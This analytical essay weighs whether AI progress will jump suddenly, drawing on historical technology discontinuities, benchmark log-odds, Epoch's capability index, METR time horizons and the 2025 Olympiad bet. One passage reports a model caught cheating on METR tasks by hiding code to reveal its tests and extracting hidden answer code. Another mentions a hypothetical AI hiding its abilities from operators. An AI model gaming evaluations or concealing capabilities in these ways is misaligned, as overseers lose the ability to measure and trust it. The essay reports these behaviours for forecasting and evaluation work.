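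AlphaFold 2 is probably Yudkowsky's best recent example of a jump. He credited DeepMind with knowing how to combine many existing pieces when nobody else did, and the scores fit that description. But in July 2021, seven months after the results came out, an academic group in Seattle published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Biologists now use predicted structures routinely, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but new drugs still need years of trials. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had made little difference outside the laboratory, which he blamed on bureaucracy.

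### The atomic bomb

The usual measure for explosives is how much TNT it takes to match the power of one unit of their weight. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

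AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to cause an explosion of a given size, though they call this evidence weak. Shulman, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, argued that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Destroying a city in one night also wasn't new. In March 1945, 279 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo and killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did five months later.

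Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, saying that one could surely find some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, such as destruction per dollar for the whole arms industry. It's fair to object to choosing the measure afterwards, but cost is a natural measure because an army wants as much destruction as its budget will buy. Weight matters too, because a bomber can carry only so much, and after 1945 one aircraft could do the work of hundreds. I would count the bomb as a real jump on a measure that mattered, and as the only one of the four cases that had a large effect on the world at once.

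### What AI Impacts found when they looked for jumps

Four cases that one side picked can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts tried to collect a larger set. They searched online, drew on their own knowledge, and offered a reward for suggestions. For each promising invention, they chose measures they could find historical data for. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, though in many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend.

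| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
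| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these inventions had little practical value at first. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could throw a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

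These examples suggest that jumps happen partly because it's easier to improve one feature abruptly if you don't mind making the others worse. AI Impacts separated trends in product features, such as a ship's size, from trends in overall performance, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six performance trends averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was as long as a century. This fits Christiano's view, because people compete on overall performance, but six trends is a small sample.

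Thresholds are the other main reason. In 1903, the Wright Flyer was as fast as an ocean liner. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships' crossing speeds. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for the next 16 years, but none could fly that far. The first that could was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles are an even clearer case. An unpowered object has to leave at about 7,000 knots to come down on the other side of the ocean, so any missile that could make the crossing would be far faster than an aeroplane.

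Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the missile's jump. The same may be true of AI. If an ability becomes useful only above some level, its effects may appear suddenly, but people who measure the ability itself can tell when it is approaching that level. Such measurements wouldn't help with the AI Yudkowsky describes, which hides what it can do, because its operators couldn't measure the ability properly.

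Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, AI progress would probably stay faster after a jump, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will return to its old rate.

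### Is the base rate 24% or 5%?

Of the trends AI Impacts studied, 32% had at least one large and clear jump. But AI Impacts went looking for trends with jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often they occur in similar technologies.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He read a little about each and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of these 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

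In MIRI's September 2021 discussions, Shah supposed that about one technology in twenty has an immediate large effect on the world, as nuclear weapons did, and said he saw no particular reason to put the chance for AI far from 5%. Sempere objected in a comment on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* that his own base rate was much higher.

Shah answered that 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but for AI he was asking about a jump specifically around human level. He also thought that sixty years of work had probably used up the easy discoveries, that nobody could name anything that would cause the jump, and that Yudkowsky was predicting a much bigger jump than most of those on Sempere's list. He said these reasons together would put his estimate far below 5% if he ignored the chance that his whole way of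 thinking was wrong.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates cover a specific period. Sempere's adjusted guess was a 30% chance that AI jumps at all and, if it does, about a 2% chance of a jump in any given year. The chance of a jump in a particular five-year period is then 0.30 × (1 − 0.98^5), or about 3%. That is below Shah's starting figure, even though Sempere had raised his estimate for AI. But the calculation assumes that a jump is no more likely around human level than at any other time. Yudkowsky thinks it is much more likely there, and a list of other technologies provides no evidence on whether he is right.

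The 24% figure is also uncertain, because with a sample of 50, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 14% to 37%. Sempere's judgements are also subjective, as he says. His data file, *Added techprior database* (2020), counts aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", but airspeed made no big jump until 1956. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found that his group had studied seven of the technologies Sempere rated as big jumps and confirmed three of them.

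As with the bomb, whether an invention counts as a jump depends on the measure. Sempere counted the type of transistor now used in almost all chips as a jump, because engineers could make it so much smaller than its predecessor. But the economist William Nordhaus's figures for computing power per dollar show almost no change of pace when that transistor appeared in 1959. Another commenter doubted that distinguishing jumps from continuous progress was useful, since with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph. He suggested asking whether progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

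### Did physics or history decide what the first bomb could do?

Rob Bensinger, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, thought it was a mistake to give base rates much weight here. He argued that physics doesn't depend on what people regard as a big impact. In his view, someone who wants to know what the first city-destroying bomb will do should study how such a bomb could work, and spend little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope. He compared using a general base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not stock books, because most shops don't.

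The power of the atomic bomb could be estimated much more accurately from physics than from the trend in earlier explosives. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a uranium bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about 15 times that, but somebody extending the thousand-year trend in explosives would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

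Shah accepted that "totally new physics" is a good reason to set an old trend aside, and asked what the equivalent was for AI. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do. That would be the equivalent if it were true, but Shah wasn't convinced. Bensinger answered that people are the known example of general intelligence, and that we should judge an AI with the same general ability by what that ability makes possible.

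I think Bensinger is right that a good calculation is better evidence than a base rate, but nobody has such a calculation for AI. Frisch and Peierls could work from measured properties of uranium. We can't calculate from the human example how strong the first general AI will be, or how much better it will be than the system before it. Until somebody can, the record of other technologies deserves some weight, though not enough to justify great confidence.

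### Is AI an innovation or an industry?

Christiano explains these exceptions, like the jump in Go, by how few people were working on the problem. Few people competed with the Wrights, for example, because there was little money in the first aeroplane. An innovation can appear suddenly, but it usually starts out small and not very useful, and generally takes a lot of work to become valuable. By the time it has a large effect, it has become an industry, where many separate improvements add up to a fairly smooth trend.

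He thought the atomic bomb was close to the limit of what was plausible. It took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, and he thought it was no coincidence that the country that spent the most on weapons built it. By his figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project made up only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. A rich country could therefore make a large bet on an unproven idea without giving up much else.

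Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, but said Christiano also needed to assume that AGI will cost something like $100 billion, that several groups will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will already buy a large benefit. In his experience, research often depends on 20 people, or perhaps 200, and a core team of more than about 50 seldom works well.

AI spending is now clearly on the scale of an industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, and in spring 2026 they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to *Financial Times* figures that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Much of this pays for data centres that run AI. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so the companies' planned investment for 2026 is more than twenty times as much, even after adjusting for inflation.

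The growth of AI spending makes it less likely that one project will jump ahead by outspending the rest. In the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant considered a secret government AI project as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project. It would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time, which cost about $100 million. But spending on the largest training runs was growing so fast that this amounted to slightly under four years of progress. Today nobody could outspend the leading companies by nearly that much, though one of them could still surprise the others by putting much more of its computing power into a single system.

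A jump that comes from an idea is harder to rule out, because a small group can come up with one. Three people built AlexNet, and eight wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Shulman answered that the thousands of ideas people have already tried in computer science rarely made that much difference individually. He thought a sudden leap in method would be an extra miracle, which would have to happen just as AI was starting to speed up its own development. He said he would conclude that the world works as Yudkowsky describes if AI suddenly became much better at programming or competition mathematics because of one local discovery, without a matching increase in computing power.

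The closest thing to this so far is probably the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and it was far better at mathematics than earlier models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its method. A competitor therefore needed about four months to catch up with an important new idea. Christiano expects industries to behave this way, and AI companies have far more reason to copy one another than the Wrights' contemporaries had. But four months would be a long lead if the new idea let an AI do most of the research needed to find the next one.

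## Can benchmark trends be extended past human level?

Christiano's claim that industries improve smoothly depends on having something to measure. In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked him how he would measure the progress from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to GPT-3, and whether any metric would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Christiano preferred to talk about particular uses. He said AI systems improve gradually at useful tasks, whether one measures their speed or the quality of the result. He expected continuous improvement in AI research too, where one could measure how well an AI makes further progress in AI without human input. He added that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, so the step between them was large.

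Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had very few uses because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is worth almost nothing. Christiano thought these gaps mattered less than the fact that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

The next day, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4's benchmark results landed on the expected line but it didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He said something similar had happened with Moore's law, where people kept the graphs looking steady by changing the axes even though home computers sped up much less in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Shulman replied that benchmark scores correlated well with people's impressions of how much sense a model makes, and that he expected this to continue. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and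 was much better in conversation than GPT-3, so Shulman was right in that case.

Their views on the long run were closer. Shulman relied on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's error in predicting text falls as its developers use more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that each tenfold increase in computing power lowers this error by about 11%. Since the laws had held over eight or nine tenfold increases, Shulman said he was pretty confident they would hold for the next couple, but not for another ten. Yudkowsky thought that the trends on graphs eventually stop, and that they stop meaning what they used to even earlier. He has a point about meaning, since nobody can tell from an 11% lower error whether a model has learned to repair a program. Forecasters therefore mostly extend benchmark scores, which have problems of their own.

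### Why scores flatten near human level

Gains in a benchmark score have to shrink near 100%, as they did for the imaginary chess program that gained 50 Elo points a year. Converting scores to log-odds removes most of this effect. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Score | Gain in percentage points | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
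|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 999 | 6.9 |

The steps from 50% to 90% and from 90% to 99% are nearly equal in log-odds, though the first adds 40 percentage points and the second only 9. Elo ratings are also based on log-odds, so they have no ceiling.

Test designers usually choose questions that experts can answer, so expert scores are close to the maximum, and models' scores start to flatten at about the point where they catch up with experts. A forecaster who looks only at percentages could easily conclude that AI progress slows at human level, when the scores flattened because they were near the maximum.

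Converting scores to log-odds can't add information that the benchmark didn't measure. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so near the top one lucky guess can look like months of progress. Errors in the answer key also limit what the scores can show. If five of the 100 official answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 95, which gives log-odds of 2.9, and more capable successors get the same score.

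When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, which starts a new series of scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why nobody can combine these series into one trend by eye. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but couldn't have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models had exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

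New benchmarks can mislead in the other direction. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November covering chip design, law, quantitative trading and eight other fields. The best model scores 12%. But people who write a frontier benchmark want tasks that current models fail, so the low starting score partly reflects how they chose the tasks. Comparing that score with 99% on an old test shows nothing about progress unless something connects the two tests.

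### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The choice of scoring rule can also produce a jump. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

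Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford objected in 2023 that the scoring rules were responsible. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. As in Shulman's long chains of reasoning, small errors multiply. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets a whole five-digit answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it's 77%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth. They also used more test questions and found that the smaller models did better than chance.

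Later work partly supported the existence of thresholds. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their error in predicting text and found that, on several tests of knowledge and mathematics, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain value. The pattern held when they gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training a small model further on a task can reveal an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models, and used this to predict thresholds in models trained with up to four times the computing power. OpenAI had already predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

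On balance this evidence favours Christiano, because people can often find a measure that changes smoothly even when another jumps, though only those already tracking the smooth measure would see the jump coming. For some purposes, however, all-or-nothing scoring is the right choice even though it shows a jump, because an engineer who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with four of its five digits right.

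### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tries to solve the problem of short-lived benchmarks with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have taken more than one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On a harder test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. If both tests have the same slope, B is 2 log-odds units ahead of A, and C is 2 units ahead of B. So C is 4 units ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test. On the old test, C would score about 98%, and the gap between B and C would look small.

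Epoch chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch analysed data up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the old pace from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, more than a year of progress at the new pace. As with Go programs, the pace changed while the systems were still well below professionals, in this case at most professional work.

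Record scores in Epoch AI's table have risen at a steady pace since August 2025. They went from 150 for GPT-5 that month to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, which keeps the average rate since GPT-5 at 15 points a year. The margins of error are about 3 points in each direction, so a change of pace lasting only a few months would be hard to detect.

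A single score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the two scales are comparable, Astra is about five months further along in mathematics than in software engineering. The index ranks models only against one another and has no mark for human level. Models pass the human scores on its various benchmarks at different times.

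Evidence of a recent acceleration also depends on which models are counted, and it is much stronger when unreleased ones are included. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can still be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

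But one company can speed up while the field doesn't. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

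### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's best-known measure uses units that people can understand without any statistics. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the number:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
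2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

In the simplest curve of this type, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a 16-hour horizon then has even odds on a 16-hour task and odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, on a four-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean a model is reliable on tasks of that length. It also doesn't mean the model works unattended for that long, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

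The people METR timed have about five years' experience on average, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker, so the horizon would be shorter if measured in that person's working time.

The measured pace depends on the start date chosen for the trend. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, when it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The last column of the table extends each trend by two years from the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

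| Models included since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts for late 2027 range from less than two working weeks to forty, though all three trends come from the same research group and much the same data. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old collection and 89 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of some recent models.

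### Why the scale gives out at 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best models now complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so their 50% point is longer than most of the tasks, and the estimate depends on a few results. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

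The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and the three trends in the table predict horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours by then. All three predictions are within the interval, so the result couldn't show which trend was right. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

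Stronger models also find ways around a test. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested the same way. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. In the title of a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

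### One model, two scores

Results can depend on the test conditions even when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles that resemble small video games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model can see as it works. With the adapted harness, Astra was more efficient than the human comparison group on 96% of levels.

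The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is 5.8 units of log-odds. Changing the harness raised the score to 99.9%, which adds another 6.4. The comparison is rough, because the score measures efficiency as well as success and 99.9% is close to the ceiling, but the harness made about as much difference as half a year of very fast progress. It also determines whether Astra scores above or below human level.

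The standard harness tests all models under the same conditions, so its results are suited to comparing them, while the adapted harness shows what Astra can do with tools designed for it. Switching from one to the other partway through a trend would produce a jump that came largely from the harness. ARC Prize's organisers also warn that saturating their benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because its closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

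### Must the time horizon become infinite?

Extending METR's trend to human level raises a more theoretical problem. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. The group argues that the horizon must at some point rise faster than exponentially. If an AI does as well as people on tasks of every length, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% at any length, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, the doubling time must have shortened along the way.

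The group also has a more intuitive reason to expect a speed-up. Somebody who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-day projects to two-day projects may require many. Ngo's guess that every tenfold increase in length is about equally hard implies no such speed-up.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

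| Doublings | Horizon | Time if each takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 months' work | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 8 years' work | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 8,400 years' work | 80 months | 35 months |
| All | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The answer depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the total is 80 months, and at 15% it's 27 months. The starting horizon makes no difference to the final date. An AI with a horizon of one second would also reach infinity in 40 months if its first doubling took 4 months. A model of progress shouldn't inspire much confidence if its forecasts barely depend on how capable today's AI is. The physicist who blogs as titotal made a similar criticism of the AI 2027 model in June 2025, showing that its forecasts hardly changed when he gave it absurdly short starting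 horizons.

The evidence that doubling times are shrinking is mixed. METR tested several curves on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but a single lasting increase in pace would explain this as well as continuous acceleration would.

The ECI provides a rough check for the past year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the fourth would have taken 2.9 months, and the index would by then have been rising by about 20 points a year, but it was still rising by about 15. The margins of error are too wide for this to refute the AI Futures argument, and the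 rule of thumb could change as horizons grow, but so far the index doesn't support the argument.

The argument also has a gap, because it shows that growth must become faster than exponential at some point before the horizon becomes infinite, but not when. At a steady four months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon would reach 100 years of work in about four and a half years. The argument would still be valid if the acceleration started only then, when hardly anyone would care whether the horizon was finite.

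### What an infinite horizon would mean

Steady improvement can produce an infinite horizon. For example, a model might have log-odds of success of 5 (a 99.3% chance) on a one-minute task, with the log-odds falling by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. If developers gradually reduce this penalty to zero, the horizon becomes infinite.

| Log-odds lost per doubling of length | Success on a 17-hour task | Success on a one-year task | 50% time horizon |
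|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 17 hours |
| 0.4 | 73% | 15% | 97 hours |
| 0.3 | 88% | 48% | 1,730 hours |
| 0.2 | 95% | 84% | 280 years' work |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 9 billion years' work |
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | Infinite |

The penalty falls by the same amount from each row to the next, and the log-odds of success on any one task rise in equal steps. Only the horizon becomes infinite in the last row, where the success rate on a one-year task rises from 96% to 99.3%. This happens because the horizon is calculated by dividing by the penalty, which reaches zero in that row. The useful change happened earlier, when the model went from almost always failing at one-year tasks to usually completing them. That change is large, and it could be fast if the penalty falls quickly, but the success rates are enough to show it.

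The table also shows why METR's measure can't track the pace of progress above human level. Its difficulty scale is based on people who succeeded at the tasks, so a model that does as well as they do at every task length already has an infinite horizon. A later model might do the same work better, or find solutions that no person would, but its horizon couldn't increase. To follow progress beyond that point, researchers would need to measure something else, such as quality, cost, or results in direct competition.

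### From benchmark tasks to real work

Yudkowsky's warning that a trend can continue after the graph has lost its meaning applies most clearly to everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, and few involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and he thinks the tasks differ so much from office work that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since models that have advanced from four-minute programming tasks to twelve-hour ones have obviously become more useful to programmers. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

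Naam compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths he would have expected from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed contractors, and experts who know a project may work up to ten times faster. Even when divided by ten to allow for this, the expected lengths are three or four times too long.

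A constant factor would barely affect a forecast of pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months but improve at the same rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the benchmark's pace won't predict the pace of useful work, whether models are below human level or above it.

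Four months at one company is a short record, however, and the tasks weren't fixed. Researchers may give better models vaguer and harder requests, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. To separate slow progress from harder requests, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of real projects.

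## What has happened where recent models passed human baselines?

Researchers have fixed tasks with human scores for mathematics, visual puzzles and a few other skills, and since 2024 models have passed several of those scores. Mathematics is the best documented, partly because people can check the answers and partly because Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down their forecasts years in advance.

### The Olympiad wager

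The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about one in twelve wins a gold medal. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records both forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, for at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16%.

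Both men therefore thought gold unlikely. They were betting reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano basically agreed.

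At the International Math Olympiad in July 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later OpenAI announced a gold-level score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that an experimental language model had worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. Both models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's judges graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions.

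Christiano lost on gold but was right about the hardest problem, the sixth, which neither model solved. His rule for choosing the hardest problem had mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved. The rule counted the third problem as the hardest that year because it was in combinatorics and the sixth was in algebra, and the system failed to solve the third.

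The deadline also caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the end of 2025. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for the stricter condition that the AI had to be built before the Olympiad. He later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

Other forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament that put the same question to specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments). The specialists gave gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. In 2025 the institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

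### What did the wager test?

Christiano had warned beforehand that the result would be weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Nobody had a series of yearly Olympiad scores for machines, and little money had gone into automatic theorem proving. The failed forecasts were informed guesses, so they aren't evidence against extrapolation where a good series exists.

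He had also said that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where people put their effort than on the steady growth of models. But he said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened.

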